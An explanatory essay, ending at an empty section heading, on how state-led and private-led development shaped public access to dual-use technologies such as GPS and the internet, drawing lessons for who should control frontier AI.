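# State-Led and Private-Led Development of Dual-Use Technologies: Who Gained Access, and What It Suggests for Frontier AI

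## What do "state-led", "private-led" and "broader access" mean?

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. Examples include GPS (the American satellite navigation system), the internet, satellite imaging, nuclear power, vaccines and encryption. These six reached the public on very different terms. Anyone with a receiver can use GPS for free, while most countries have no nuclear power station. Governments led the work on some of them and private bodies led the work on others, usually with substantial involvement from both. Their history is relevant to whether more people get to use a dual-use technology, and on better terms, when states develop and control it or when private bodies do.

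People now ask this about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build most of these models. In June 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) put the fund at roughly $7 trillion and its yearly payment to every American at more than $1,000. Interest in public ownership goes beyond the left. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had privately pitched a government ownership stake to Trump administration officials well before Sanders went public. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for full nationalisation because he considers AI too dangerous for its present owners. Khanna (2026), in *Who should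 own AI?*, a column in Singapore's Straits Times, would rather have the state as referee than as main player.

Sanders's bill would mainly move profits from AI into public hands, while nationalisation would also bring decisions about what the companies build and whom they serve under public control.

### Dual-use technology

European Union law defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. They sort 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo vessel, for example, but many military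 drones look the same as civilian ones. Nuclear technology is low on both measures because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it serves only a narrow range of tasks. In their account, this is why states could accept intrusive inspections of it.

The first property that Vaynman and Volpe use to explain treaties also matters for access. If a government can tell civilian users from military ones, it can give the technology only to the civilians. Otherwise, it has to allow both or refuse both.

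The EU's definition leaves out non-military dangers. Criminals use encryption, and some of the laboratory skills used to make vaccines would also help someone trying to make a pathogen, so "otherwise dangerous" belongs in the definition. The six technologies also differ in ways that limit any lesson for AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that they vary in the resources they require, whether they are used mainly in the public or private sector, and whether they have physical assets that someone can control.

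### Four roles behind "who developed it"

Asking who developed a technology conflates four roles: paying for the work, designing and building the technology, operating it day to day, and setting the terms of access. The operator is often not the builder. The terms of access are the licences, prices, contracts and laws that determine who may use the technology and how.

One of these jobs can move between the state and private firms while the others stay where they are. For example, private firms built US military aircraft both before and after the Second World War, but the government took over paying for development. The economist Charles Hitch described this change in a comment printed with *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* by Kenneth Arrow (1962). Before the war, the US Army Air Corps held competitions for new aircraft. Companies built prototypes with their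 own money, the winner got a production contract, and the losers lost what they had spent. By the time Hitch was writing, companies submitted only drawings and the Air Force paid the winner to develop the aircraft, because a new model could cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop.

Control over access terms can shift even faster. On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after a US government directive to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic had built the models and was running them, but the government overrode its access terms in an afternoon.

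Development is state-led, then, when a government body funds the work and decides what to build and who may use it. It is private-led when a company, a charity or an independent researcher makes those decisions, whatever public money is involved. Few technologies fit either label in full. The main holders of each role are these:

| Technology | Funder | Developer | Operator | Sets access terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
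| GPS | US government | US military and its contractors | US military | US government |
| Internet | US government at first, later private investors | Universities and contractors, later companies | Mostly private network companies | Network companies, under national law |
| Satellite imaging | Governments and private investors | Space agencies and companies | Public agencies and companies | Agencies for public images; companies, under government licence, for commercial ones |
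| Nuclear power | Governments, later also utilities | State laboratories and reactor manufacturers | State-owned and private utilities | National regulators and exporting governments |
| Vaccines | Governments, charities and companies | Public laboratories, universities and companies | Mostly private manufacturers, with health services giving the doses | Patent holders and manufacturers, by contract with governments and other buyers |
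| Encryption | Governments, companies and individuals | Academics, companies, independent programmers and intelligence agencies | Whoever runs the software | Patent holders and software authors; governments, through export controls |

Only GPS has one government in nearly every role, though contractors built the satellites. Governments appear in the last column for every technology, including encryption, where private individuals did much of the work that reached the public. An export control is a legal rule that requires a licence to supply a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It gives a state some control over technologies it neither paid for nor built.

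### Access and benefit-sharing

Access has five parts that can change independently: who may use a technology, what they pay, how good a version they get, how long they wait for it, and whether the supplier or a government can later take it away.

Private inventors have chosen opposite ends of this scale. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors got it only after 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar design, and within a decade it was part of standard practice. By contrast, when Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company filed an open patent, so rival car makers could copy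 the belt without paying royalties. Neither device is dual-use in any serious sense, but the two cases show why access terms should not be inferred from ownership.

The price of access includes the cost of running a technology, which can be high even when the licence is free. In early 2025, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it took to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The cheapest set-up needed eight specialised processors, at an initial cost of at least $200,000 before servers. The paper argues that release and access are different things, and that access also depends on whether people have the skill to operate a system and whether it works well for their purposes, for instance in their language. Yoruba speakers may be able to use a model but get poor answers in Yoruba.

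Revocable access is access that the supplier or a government can withdraw after people have come to depend on it. Users of Fable 5 had this kind of access. Someone running a downloaded model does not face that risk, and Solaiman and colleagues list stability as an advantage of local hosting. They also note that nobody can monitor such a copy well, so a malicious user's access is as secure as an honest user's.

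Benefit-sharing, by contrast, means passing on gains from a technology, such as income or health, including to people who neither control nor use it. A vaccine programme helps people who never receive a dose, because they are less likely to catch the disease when fewer people around them are infected. A person may also use a foreign company's service every day and gain little from it, while the profits and the tax on them go to another country. Under Sanders's fund, an American who never uses AI would get the yearly payment, but a heavy user in Kenya would not.

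Writers on AI often use the term more broadly. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) applies it to sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. This list is useful for policy, but it makes access one kind of benefit, and the historical cases are easier to judge when access and benefit are kept separate. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a similar distinction when they argue that everyone has a claim to gain materially from advanced technology, which is more than a claim to an opportunity to gain.

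### Rivalry, excludability and marginal cost

Some technologies are easier to share than others, whoever leads their development, and three ideas from economics explain much of the difference. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if someone can withhold it from people who have not paid or are not authorised. Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more user. Economists call a good public when it is neither rival nor excludable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* stresses that this definition has little to do with whether a government or a firm supplies the good.

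A broadcast signal is not rival, because a second listener takes nothing from the first and adds nothing to the broadcaster's costs. Whether the signal is excludable depends on the equipment. Anyone with a set could pick up analogue radio, but a digital broadcaster can scramble its signal and sell the key. A vaccine dose is both rival and excludable, and every further dose costs money to make and deliver. The protection that vaccinated people give their neighbours is neither rival nor excludable. A published algorithm costs almost nothing to copy and is hard to withhold, unless a patent gives its owner the right to stop people using it. The computer that runs the algorithm is an ordinary private good, meaning that it is both rival and excludable.

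The usual argument for state funding is about goods like the unscrambled signal. Suppose a radio station costs 150 and two people each value it at 100. It is worth building because its total value is 200, and if they split the bill, each gains 25. But if only one of them pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so nobody builds the station. A tax solves this by making both of them pay.

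Excludability is also partly a matter of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Boudewijn Bouckaert with the suggestion that when a government supplies a good, nobody has a reason to invent ways to exclude people who do not pay. If so, a technology may be open because a state led its development, and in that case its openness cannot independently explain why the state was the right body to lead.

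### Two starting hypotheses

One simple hypothesis is that states can give away what firms must charge for. Its strongest form comes from Arrow's paper, where he argued that the information produced by invention should be free to users apart from the cost of transmitting it. Any higher price excludes some users without saving any resources. If a program costs nothing to copy and its owner charges $10, someone who would have got $6 of value from it goes without, and that $6 is lost. But an inventor earns nothing from users at a price of zero, so a private inventor has to restrict the use of the invention to recover its cost, and a more effective restriction leaves the invention more underused.

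Arrow also worked out how much of an invention's value the inventor could keep. If a new process cuts the cost of making something from $10 to $8 in a competitive industry, the inventor can charge manufacturers a royalty of $2 a unit. The price stays at $10, and buyers gain nothing. Buyers get a share only when the saving is so large that the most profitable price falls below $10. Tax funding avoids this problem because the inventor's reward doesn't depend on what users pay. Arrow concluded that government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, should finance research. Private contractors could still carry it out, so his argument concerns who funds the research and the terms of access, and has little bearing on who should build the technology. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that private firms may not price their products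 for broad distribution and that an international public body could acquire or develop systems for people whom the market serves badly.

The rival hypothesis is that firms must find users and cut prices to win them, while states restrict technologies they consider dangerous. Once a firm has paid to develop a technology with a low marginal cost, it profits from every extra customer who pays more than that cost. Competitors and imitators push the price down further. A defence ministry gains no revenue from a new civilian user, and its officials take the blame if an enemy uses the technology.

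The best evidence for the commercial half of this is Nordhaus (2004), *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, which concluded that most of the benefit of technological change between 1948 and 2001 passed to consumers. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* puts innovators' share at about 2.2% of the total gain. They capture some 7% at first, but their share then declines. Arrow's royalty-collecting inventor, who keeps all the gain from a modest improvement, seems to be rare in practice. But the estimate is an average for American business, and it doesn't show how the consumers' share was divided between rich and poor, or how long anyone waited to benefit. For AI, Clare, Manning and Dennis note in a summary of the benefit-sharing report that prices for advanced models are falling rapidly and that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models. They give this as a reason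 deliberate benefit-sharing might prove redundant.

The order to Anthropic is a recent example of a state restricting what it fears, and even advocates of public programmes expect some narrowing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to build frontier AI, which could get the most advanced chips first and perhaps exclusively. It says the partnership would probably improve security and raise safety standards, but concedes that it might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security or wealth-sharing.

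The two hypotheses are logically compatible. Arrow's argument establishes what a state can do with a technology that costs nothing to share, while the rival hypothesis predicts what officials will want to do with it. They differ most clearly on a technology that costs little to share and is useful to an enemy, such as a navigation signal from a military satellite.

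## How did a military navigation system become free for everyone?

The US government funds and controls GPS, but contractors such as Rockwell and Lockheed Martin built the satellites, and private companies make most of the receivers. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) puts the number of users at 6 billion, none of whom pays a fee for the signal. Yet for most of the 1990s, the government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate.

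### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and constantly broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A signal from 20,000 km overhead takes about 0.067 seconds to arrive. The timing must be very precise, because an error of a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

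A receiver with a perfect clock could fix its position from its distances to three satellites. Ordinary receivers don't have perfect clocks, so they need a fourth satellite. *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019) explains that the receiver then solves for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, altitude and the error in its own clock. Because the calculation corrects the clock, a cheap receiver also supplies very accurate time, which phone networks, power grids and stock exchanges use.

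GPS satellites broadcast signals and receivers send nothing back, so an extra user costs the operator nothing. But the fixed costs are considerable. The president's budget for 2001 requested $0.5 billion to maintain and modernise GPS, according to the US government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*.

GPS still didn't have to be open to everyone. The original satellites sent a civilian code and a military one. To measure a signal's travel time, a receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it until it matches the signal. The civilian code repeats every millisecond and has only about a thousand possible alignments, so any receiver can find the right one in a fraction of a second. The military code repeats once a week and has roughly 6 trillion. The military also encrypts it, and Porteous and Kaplan report that this effectively kept other users out. The government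 could presumably have encrypted the civilian code too and charged for access.

### Selective Availability

The Pentagon feared that enemies would use the civilian signal to guide weapons. In March 1990 it began using Selective Availability, which added errors to the satellites' clocks and the orbital data they broadcast. Only military receivers could remove these errors. They were accurate to 16 metres, compared with about 101 metres for civilian receivers.

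An error budget from the National Academies shows how much of this gap was deliberate. Selective Availability typically added 24 metres of error to the measured distance from each satellite. The atmosphere added 7 metres, ordinary errors in the clocks and orbital data 3.6, signal reflections 1.2 and receiver noise 0.6. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 25.3 metres. Doubling this for the typical arrangement of satellites, and again to cover about 95% of readings, gives a position error of 101.2 metres. Without the deliberate error, the same calculation gives about 32 metres. Military receivers were more accurate still because they used two frequencies to remove most of the atmospheric delay.

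Civilians worked around the degradation with differential correction, which uses an extra receiver at a precisely surveyed point. Suppose this reference station is 20,200,000 metres from a satellite, but its receiver measures 20,200,040 metres. The station broadcasts the 40-metre error by radio. A nearby boat measures its distance from the same satellite as 20,205,042 metres and subtracts 40 to get 20,205,002, which is 2 metres from the true distance of 20,205,000. The boat corrects its distance from every satellite in view this way, then uses the corrected distances to calculate its position.

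The method works because receivers near each other get almost the same error, both from the atmosphere and from what the Pentagon deliberately added. The last 2 metres of error come from sources that differ between receivers, such as receiver noise. Since the deliberate error kept changing, the station had to keep sending new corrections. The talking points give the method's accuracy as 1 to 7 metres, so a civilian with a correction service could get a more accurate position than a soldier without one.

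Private companies sold corrections by subscription. *The Global Positioning System* (Dyment 1995), a market analysis by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, listed monthly fees of $50 to $150 for accuracy of about a metre and $250 to $500 for a few centimetres. These services restored accuracy that the military had taken away, among other improvements. Federal agencies built correction services too. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, awarded a $475 million contract for one that would send corrections to aircraft by satellite. Its purposes included removing errors that the Department of Defense was inserting.

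### The decisions of 1983, 1996 and 2000

Many histories credit Ronald Reagan with opening GPS to civilians. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. On 16 September the White House (1983) offered to let civilian aircraft use GPS once the system became operational, which it expected in 1988. Larry Speakes, the deputy press secretary who read out the offer, did not mention a price.

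Civilian use was already part of the plan. Weeden (2025), a policy analysis from The Aerospace Corporation, traces it to the April 1973 Pentagon memo that established the programme and to a 1981 policy that allowed civilian access. Apart from the press release, there is no record that Reagan issued an order changing the programme. The offer still mattered politically, because officials kept citing it in later arguments over civilian use. But GPS did not become fully operational until 1995, seven years late.

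Whether users would have to pay took longer to settle. Congress ordered a study of user charges in 1984, and later asked the National Academies and a partner body to study, among other things, whether to commercialise or privatise all or part of GPS. *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy*, issued by Bill Clinton's White House in March 1996, stated that the civilian signal would be available worldwide without direct user fees and that Selective Availability would end within a decade. A board chaired jointly by the Departments of Defense and Transportation would manage the system.

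Congress also pushed the Pentagon to stop degrading the GPS signal. A provision in the *Defense Authorization Conference Report* from UNOLS, a group of American oceanographic institutions, barred the Pentagon from doing so after 1 May 1996 unless it submitted a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces without hindering other users.

Clinton ended the degradation of the civilian GPS signal at midnight on 1 May 2000, about six years before his deadline. In September 2007 the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signal, according to its web page *Selective Availability*. Once the older satellites retire, the government will no longer be able to resume the practice.

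### Why the degradation ended

Porteous and Kaplan present the episode as a lesson for AI policy and credit the speed of American innovation in both companies and the armed forces. The evidence partly supports this.

The commercial case for ending the degradation existed by 1995. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) used Dyment's analysis to estimate that the market for receivers and systems would reach about $64 billion by 2004 without the degradation, compared with $42 billion with it. This consultant's sales forecast came out before Clinton's directive, which still gave the Pentagon up to ten more years to end it. Demand alone therefore doesn't explain why the degradation ended when it did.

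Porteous and Kaplan also point to the Gulf War of 1991. US forces had only 550 portable military receivers, so soldiers taped commercial ones to their vehicles. On their account, the military was degrading equipment that its own troops relied on. But according to the official talking points, the Pentagon turned the degradation off in September 1990 to support the war and did not restore it until July 1991. Those soldiers had the full civilian signal during the fighting, and so did anyone on the Iraqi side with a receiver. It is hard to see Selective Availability as a vital safeguard if the military suspended it for a war.

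Selective Availability was also easy to evade. The National Research Council argued that any enemy capable of operating GPS-guided weapons could also use differential correction. GLONASS, Russia's satellite navigation system, broadcast an undegraded civilian signal. Pentagon officials thought most enemies would not bother to use corrections, and some believed US forces could jam or destroy the transmitters that broadcast them. The council considered even 100-metre accuracy dangerous. It recommended turning Selective Availability off immediately and jamming satellite navigation in war zones instead.

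Five years later the Pentagon agreed. Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) said that the Secretary of Defense had recommended the change and that threat assessments predicted minimal impact on national security. It added that the United States had shown it could deny GPS signals in a single region.

A powerful jammer could block the military signal along with the civilian one, because the two shared a centre frequency. The Pentagon wanted a new military signal called M-code, which puts its power on either side of that frequency. The first satellite with M-code launched only in 2005, so the new signal cannot have been a technical condition for ending Selective Availability. Porteous and Kaplan suggest that M-code was part of a political bargain. Under a 1997 agreement, the Department of Transportation would fund a second civilian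 signal while the Department of Defense looked into a new military one. The civilian code would not go live on the second frequency until the new military capability was operational. At a time of tight defence budgets, civilian demand helped the Pentagon justify the military upgrade. The agreement is weaker evidence of why Selective Availability ended than of how the Pentagon justified that upgrade.

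The degradation most likely ended because demand and workarounds had made it costly and largely pointless, and regional jamming then gave the Pentagon an acceptable replacement. Foreign competition may have affected the timing. The European Union had started its own system, Galileo, in 1999, and the council had argued that ending the degradation might forestall rivals.

### What civilian GPS was worth

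O'Connor and colleagues estimate that GPS produced about $1.4 trillion in benefits for the US private sector between 1984 and 2017, with a range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion. They interviewed almost 200 experts and surveyed land surveyors and smartphone users. They counted only what GPS added beyond the older systems that civilians would have kept using without it, such as the Loran network of ground-based radio beacons. The estimated benefit to shipping was negligible because ships already had adequate ways to navigate.

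Telecommunications accounted for half the total, at $686 billion, because precise timing lets wireless networks carry more data. Managing and routing vehicles accounted for $325 billion, and location services on phones and other devices for $216 billion.

About 90% of the benefits arose after 2010, more than a quarter of a century after Reagan's offer. In between, private firms did much of the work of making GPS affordable. A Magellan receiver cost $3,000 in 1988, so using the free signal was expensive. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) points out that the government gave away the technical specification for receivers as well as the signal. Any manufacturer could therefore enter the market, and receivers eventually became small and cheap enough to put in a phone. This part of the story fits both starting hypotheses, since the state gave away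 what cost nothing to share and competing firms cut the price of the equipment.

The $1.4 trillion figure compares having GPS with having no GPS. It doesn't measure how much of the benefit depended on the signal being free or on a government running it, and a private system with modest fees might have produced a good part of that benefit. The figure also leaves out benefits outside the United States.

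### Why other states built their own systems

Satellite navigation is expensive to duplicate, and everyone could already use GPS, but the United States could revoke other governments' access. According to Weeden, one American motive for promoting GPS as the world standard was the hope that other countries would then not build rivals and would rely on a system under US military control. The National Research Council had already recorded considerable international concern about that control. Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) warned in *The Global Positioning System*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that the United States could lose the economic and diplomatic benefits of GPS if it became an unreliable steward.

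Russia and China had a military reason not to depend on GPS, since the United States could deny them the signal in a war. Russia's system, GLONASS, dates from the Soviet period and had a full set of 24 satellites in 2010. China's system, BeiDou, covered the Asia-Pacific region by 2012 and later the whole world.

Even American allies wanted their own system. The United States had blocked European proposals for an international system and for a European share in GPS. The EU then started Galileo, partly for sovereignty and partly to support its space industry, and American attempts to dissuade it increased support for the project. The Pentagon objected particularly to a plan to put a protected Galileo signal on the same frequencies as the military M-code signal, which would have made it hard to jam one without jamming the other. In a 2004 agreement, the EU moved its signal, and both sides committed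 to compatible civilian signals and a free basic service.

Galileo also tested whether private investors would pay for satellite navigation. The European Commission wanted a private consortium to share the cost of the satellites, run them under a long concession, and recover its investment from users. Negotiations collapsed in 2007 when the two sides could not agree on who would bear the risks, including the risk of a revenue shortfall, and the EU paid for the system with public money. Because GPS was free and Galileo's basic service would be too, the consortium could have charged only for extras such as encrypted or guaranteed signals. The failure shows how hard it is to sell something that a government gives away, but it doesn't show whether a private system could have paid for itself if GPS had not existed.

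Users gained from the duplication because many phones now combine signals from several navigation systems. These phones find their position faster and more accurately, and can still find it if one system fails.

### Jamming and private alternatives

Having several systems doesn't protect civilians from deliberate interference. A jammer drowns out the satellites' signals with noise, while a spoofer transmits false ones. Governments put their civilian signals at nearby frequencies so that they would work together, but this lets a jammer block all of them without blocking the military signals. Weeden cites a 2024 report by OpsGroup, an association of people who work in international flight operations, that found interference was affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly in the Middle East, the Black Sea and areas near Russia. Some truck drivers also use jammers to hide their location from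 their employers.

Military interests contributed to this weakness, because the Pentagon wanted to be able to jam civilian signals in a war zone and so had less reason to make them resistant to jamming. US export controls also restrict sales of receivers that better resist jamming. Upgrades have been slow. Satellites have been testing a civilian signal for aviation safety since 2014, but its full use depended on more new satellites and a new ground-control system. The US Space Force cancelled that ground system in April 2026, after its cost had reached $6.3 billion. In 2024 a government advisory board warned that Galileo and BeiDou were offering more advanced services and better protection against interference than GPS.

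O'Connor and colleagues estimate that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. The Department of Transportation published tests of several commercial backups in 2021, and in 2025 the Federal Communications Commission asked for ideas for encouraging alternatives. Companies that offer alternatives have much the same problem as Galileo's investors, because they need customers who will pay for reliability when the free signal works most of the time. A phone network or an airline might pay, but most drivers probably won't, even though an outage would hurt them too.

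## Did the state or private firms bring the internet to most people?

Companies, most of them private, connected nearly everyone who now uses the internet. Before that, the US government paid for the research behind it and for part of an early national backbone, the high-capacity lines that join smaller networks together. When the government closed its backbone in 1995, estimates of the number of users worldwide ranged from about 16 million to 45 million, less than 1% of the world's population. The internet now has 6.3 billion users. Expanding access took more construction than it did for GPS, because a GPS satellite can serve another user at no extra cost, while someone has to lay a cable or build a mast before a new village can use the internet.

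### ARPANET and the open protocols

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency started ARPANET in 1969 so that researchers could share computers. The network had four sites that December and 46 by June 1974. History of Computer Communications, an online history, lists the 46 as 20 government agencies, 14 universities, 7 government contractors and 5 companies. Another online history, History of Information, gives an estimate of 2,000 users in March 1973. Vint Cerf (2009), who helped design the internet's protocols, recalled in *Users vs Hosts on ARPANET*, a message to a mailing list, that the number of users reached 50,000 "very quickly", but he gave no date.

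Only universities and companies with Pentagon contracts could join ARPANET. In 1981 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, began paying for a separate network for computer science departments without ARPANET access.

The project's most important product was TCP/IP, a pair of protocols that Cerf and Robert Kahn designed in the 1970s. The sending computer cuts a message into packets and labels each with a destination address. Routers pass the packets along, the receiving computer puts them back in order, and the sender resends any that go missing. Two networks only have to use the same packet format, so a university and a telephone company can connect their networks without rebuilding either. The government published the specifications, much as it later did for GPS receivers, and nobody needed a licence to use the protocols.

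### A public backbone with a commercial ban

NSF started its own network, NSFNET, in 1985 to link supercomputer centres, and it soon became the main backbone of the American internet. According to the history site Living Internet, NSFNET connected 217 networks in July 1988 and more than 50,000 by April 1995. One network could serve a whole campus, so the number of people with access is harder to establish. By about 1992, more than a million students, staff and researchers had access at one group of American universities alone.

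NSFNET was only partly a state project. Merit, a consortium of Michigan's public universities, ran the backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI. NSF contributed less than $3 million of the roughly $10 million annual cost, according to *Commercialization of the Internet* (Kahin, 1990), a report on a Harvard workshop. Michigan paid $1 million, and IBM and MCI covered the rest by contributing services. Universities also built their campus networks without a federal programme to pay for them.

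But NSF set the terms of access. Congress had authorised NSF to support computing primarily for research and education, so NSF barred most commercial traffic from the backbone. The rule depended on the purpose of the traffic, so a company's scientists could use the backbone for open research, but a university could not use it to advertise. A parent could email a child at college about coursework, and about other things if the use was not extensive. NSF looked into complaints but did not monitor traffic.

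The ban slowed the internet's growth by making some organisations pay for two connections, one for research and one for everything else. Kahin warned that a free backbone discouraged private investment by drawing customers to a subsidised service. But the ban kept most commercial traffic off that service, which created a market for private networks. Three commercial providers emerged around 1989, and in 1991 they set up an exchange where they could swap traffic without NSF's restrictions.

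Histories disagree about whether the ban on commercial traffic ended in 1991 or 1992 because NSF loosened it in steps. In 1989, federal officials let MCI connect its commercial email service as an experiment. According to *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic* (Curran, 2015), an account from the perspective of an engineer on one of the regional networks, a business that wanted to connect before a change in 1991 had to explain how this would support research. Some months after the change, staff could assume that it did. Purely commercial networks still faced restrictions. In October 1992, the US Congress used the *Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act of 1992* to allow NSF to support networks with substantial other uses if those uses made the networks better for research and education.

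The transition also gave some companies a questionable advantage. Merit, IBM and MCI had created a non-profit company to run the backbone, and its for-profit subsidiary sold commercial service over the same lines. Curran recalled that the subsidiary's staff reminded regional networks of both the ban and the paid service. Competitors complained. In 1993 NSF's inspector general found no serious problems with the management of the backbone, but made 17 recommendations.

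### The handover to commercial networks

Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division, distinguished commercialisation, which meant letting businesses use and supply the network, from privatisation, which meant ending the government's role in providing or subsidising it. NSF commercialised the network in stages and then planned its privatisation. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) describes how NSF chose companies to run exchange points where commercial networks could pass traffic to each other, and helped regional networks pay for new connections. All the regional networks missed the original transition deadline of 31 October 1994, some by three or four months, but the backbone closed smoothly on 30 April 1995.

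The number of users passed one billion in about 2005. More than 99% of today's users have come online since the handover, though cheaper computers and mobile phones also made that growth possible. Companies operating commercially carried out almost all of this expansion, but some of them were state-owned. The Chinese state owns the country's three main operators, and China has more than 1.1 billion internet users, over a sixth of the world total.

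### Minitel and the closed online services

In the 1980s, the most successful online service for ordinary households was France's state-run Minitel. *Funding the future* (Haddad, 2026) describes how France launched it early in the decade and gave many households a free terminal. By the end of the decade, Minitel offered banking, shopping, train tickets and news to millions of people in France. There were about 6 million terminals by the early 1990s, when the internet had perhaps 3 million users worldwide. The state telephone company charged for most services by the minute on the phone bill and passed part of the money to the businesses that supplied them.

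In the United States, CompuServe and America Online (AOL) signed up millions of paying subscribers. Each decided what its customers could see and at first gave them no access to the wider internet. Klee Dienes, a software entrepreneur whom Haddad interviewed, thinks the internet won because it had no "moat", the investors' term for something that stops competitors from building on a company's work. He adds that governments want open standards rather than the moats that investors want.

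Minitel complicates the second half of that argument. The French state ran it, but it too had a barrier to entry, since a business needed the telephone company's agreement to offer a service. Anyone with an internet connection could put a new service online without asking the network's owner, which set the internet apart from both Minitel and the American companies' services. The closed services also helped the internet spread once they connected to it. AOL gave its subscribers access to the Web in the mid-1990s and introduced a flat fee of $19.95 a month in late 1996, and millions of Americans first went online through it.

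### Gopher and the Web

The closest comparison is between two public institutions that chose different licences. In 1991 programmers at the University of Minnesota released Gopher, which let people find documents on the internet by choosing from menus. At CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva funded by European governments, Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web, which put links inside the documents. In early 1993 Gopher was far more popular than the Web.

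Minnesota then announced that businesses would have to pay a licence fee for its Gopher server software, though schools and non-profit organisations that gave information away could still use it free. The fee applied only to the university's own program, and anyone could have written a replacement because the protocol was public. But companies worried about what the university might charge for later. Berners-Lee wrote afterwards that developers asked him whether CERN would do the same, and that he pressed its managers for a clear answer. On 30 April 1993 CERN put its basic browser, server and shared code in the public domain, so anyone could use, change and redistribute them without paying.

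Public money supported both projects, so ownership cannot explain why one overtook the other. The licence could, but Mosaic, a browser from a federally funded centre at the University of Illinois, is a strong alternative explanation. Mosaic showed pictures and text on the same page and soon ran on ordinary home computers. It could also open Gopher menus, so people who switched could still use Gopher.

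The timing also suggests that the licence was not the only reason for the Web's success. Illinois released test versions of Mosaic in January 1993, before CERN's declaration, and Mosaic was free only for non-commercial use. Gopher traffic still grew about tenfold in 1993 despite the fee, while Web traffic grew more than three-thousandfold from almost nothing. The Web would probably have overtaken Gopher even if Gopher had been free. CERN's decision mattered more for what followed, because companies such as Netscape could build rival browsers and servers without fearing that CERN would charge them. By the time Minnesota made Gopher free software too, few people wanted it.

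### Who is online in 2026

The newest figures come from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. ITU (2026) estimates that 76% of the world's population uses the internet and 2 billion people do not. The gap between rich and poor countries is much larger than the gap between men and women:

| Group | Share using the internet |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% |
| Low-income countries | 32% |
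| Men | 79% |
| Women | 74% |
| Urban residents | 82% |
| Rural residents | 63% |

These disadvantages add up. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) put internet use at 14% among rural people in low-income countries and 23% across those countries overall. The rise from 23% to 32% may not be one year's growth, because ITU revises its earlier estimates as new data arrive.

The quality of internet access also varies by country. The average mobile broadband subscription uses 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries, compared with 3.4 in low-income countries. Fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks cover 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones.

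### Where private networks stop

A company extends its network as long as it expects the new customers to bring in more than they cost to serve. Suppose a mast costs $20,000 a year, including construction, and each subscriber pays $3 a month. The company needs about 560 subscribers to break even. It would build a mast in a town with 2,000 subscribers, who would bring in $72,000 a year. A village with 200 subscribers would bring in only $7,200, so the company would not build one there, even if the villagers would gain far more from the internet than they can afford to pay.

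Kahin described the same problem before the American backbone became commercial. Private providers sought customers in large cities with many laboratories, such as Boston and San Francisco, where each connection was cheap. The non-profit regional networks also had to serve remote colleges. If they spread the cost of the long lines across all their members, they charged city members more than a private competitor would. The competitor could take those members and leave the regional network with the expensive ones.

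But missing networks explain only a small part of the gap today. ITU estimates that 97% of people live within reach of at least a third-generation (3G) mobile network, which is enough for basic internet use. If 24% of people are offline and only 3% lack coverage, at least seven in eight offline people live where they could get a signal. Many of them cannot afford to go online. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average national income per person in the median country, but 6.1% in the least developed countries. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. Some people also lack the skills to use the internet or see little reason to.

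### Subsidies and satellites

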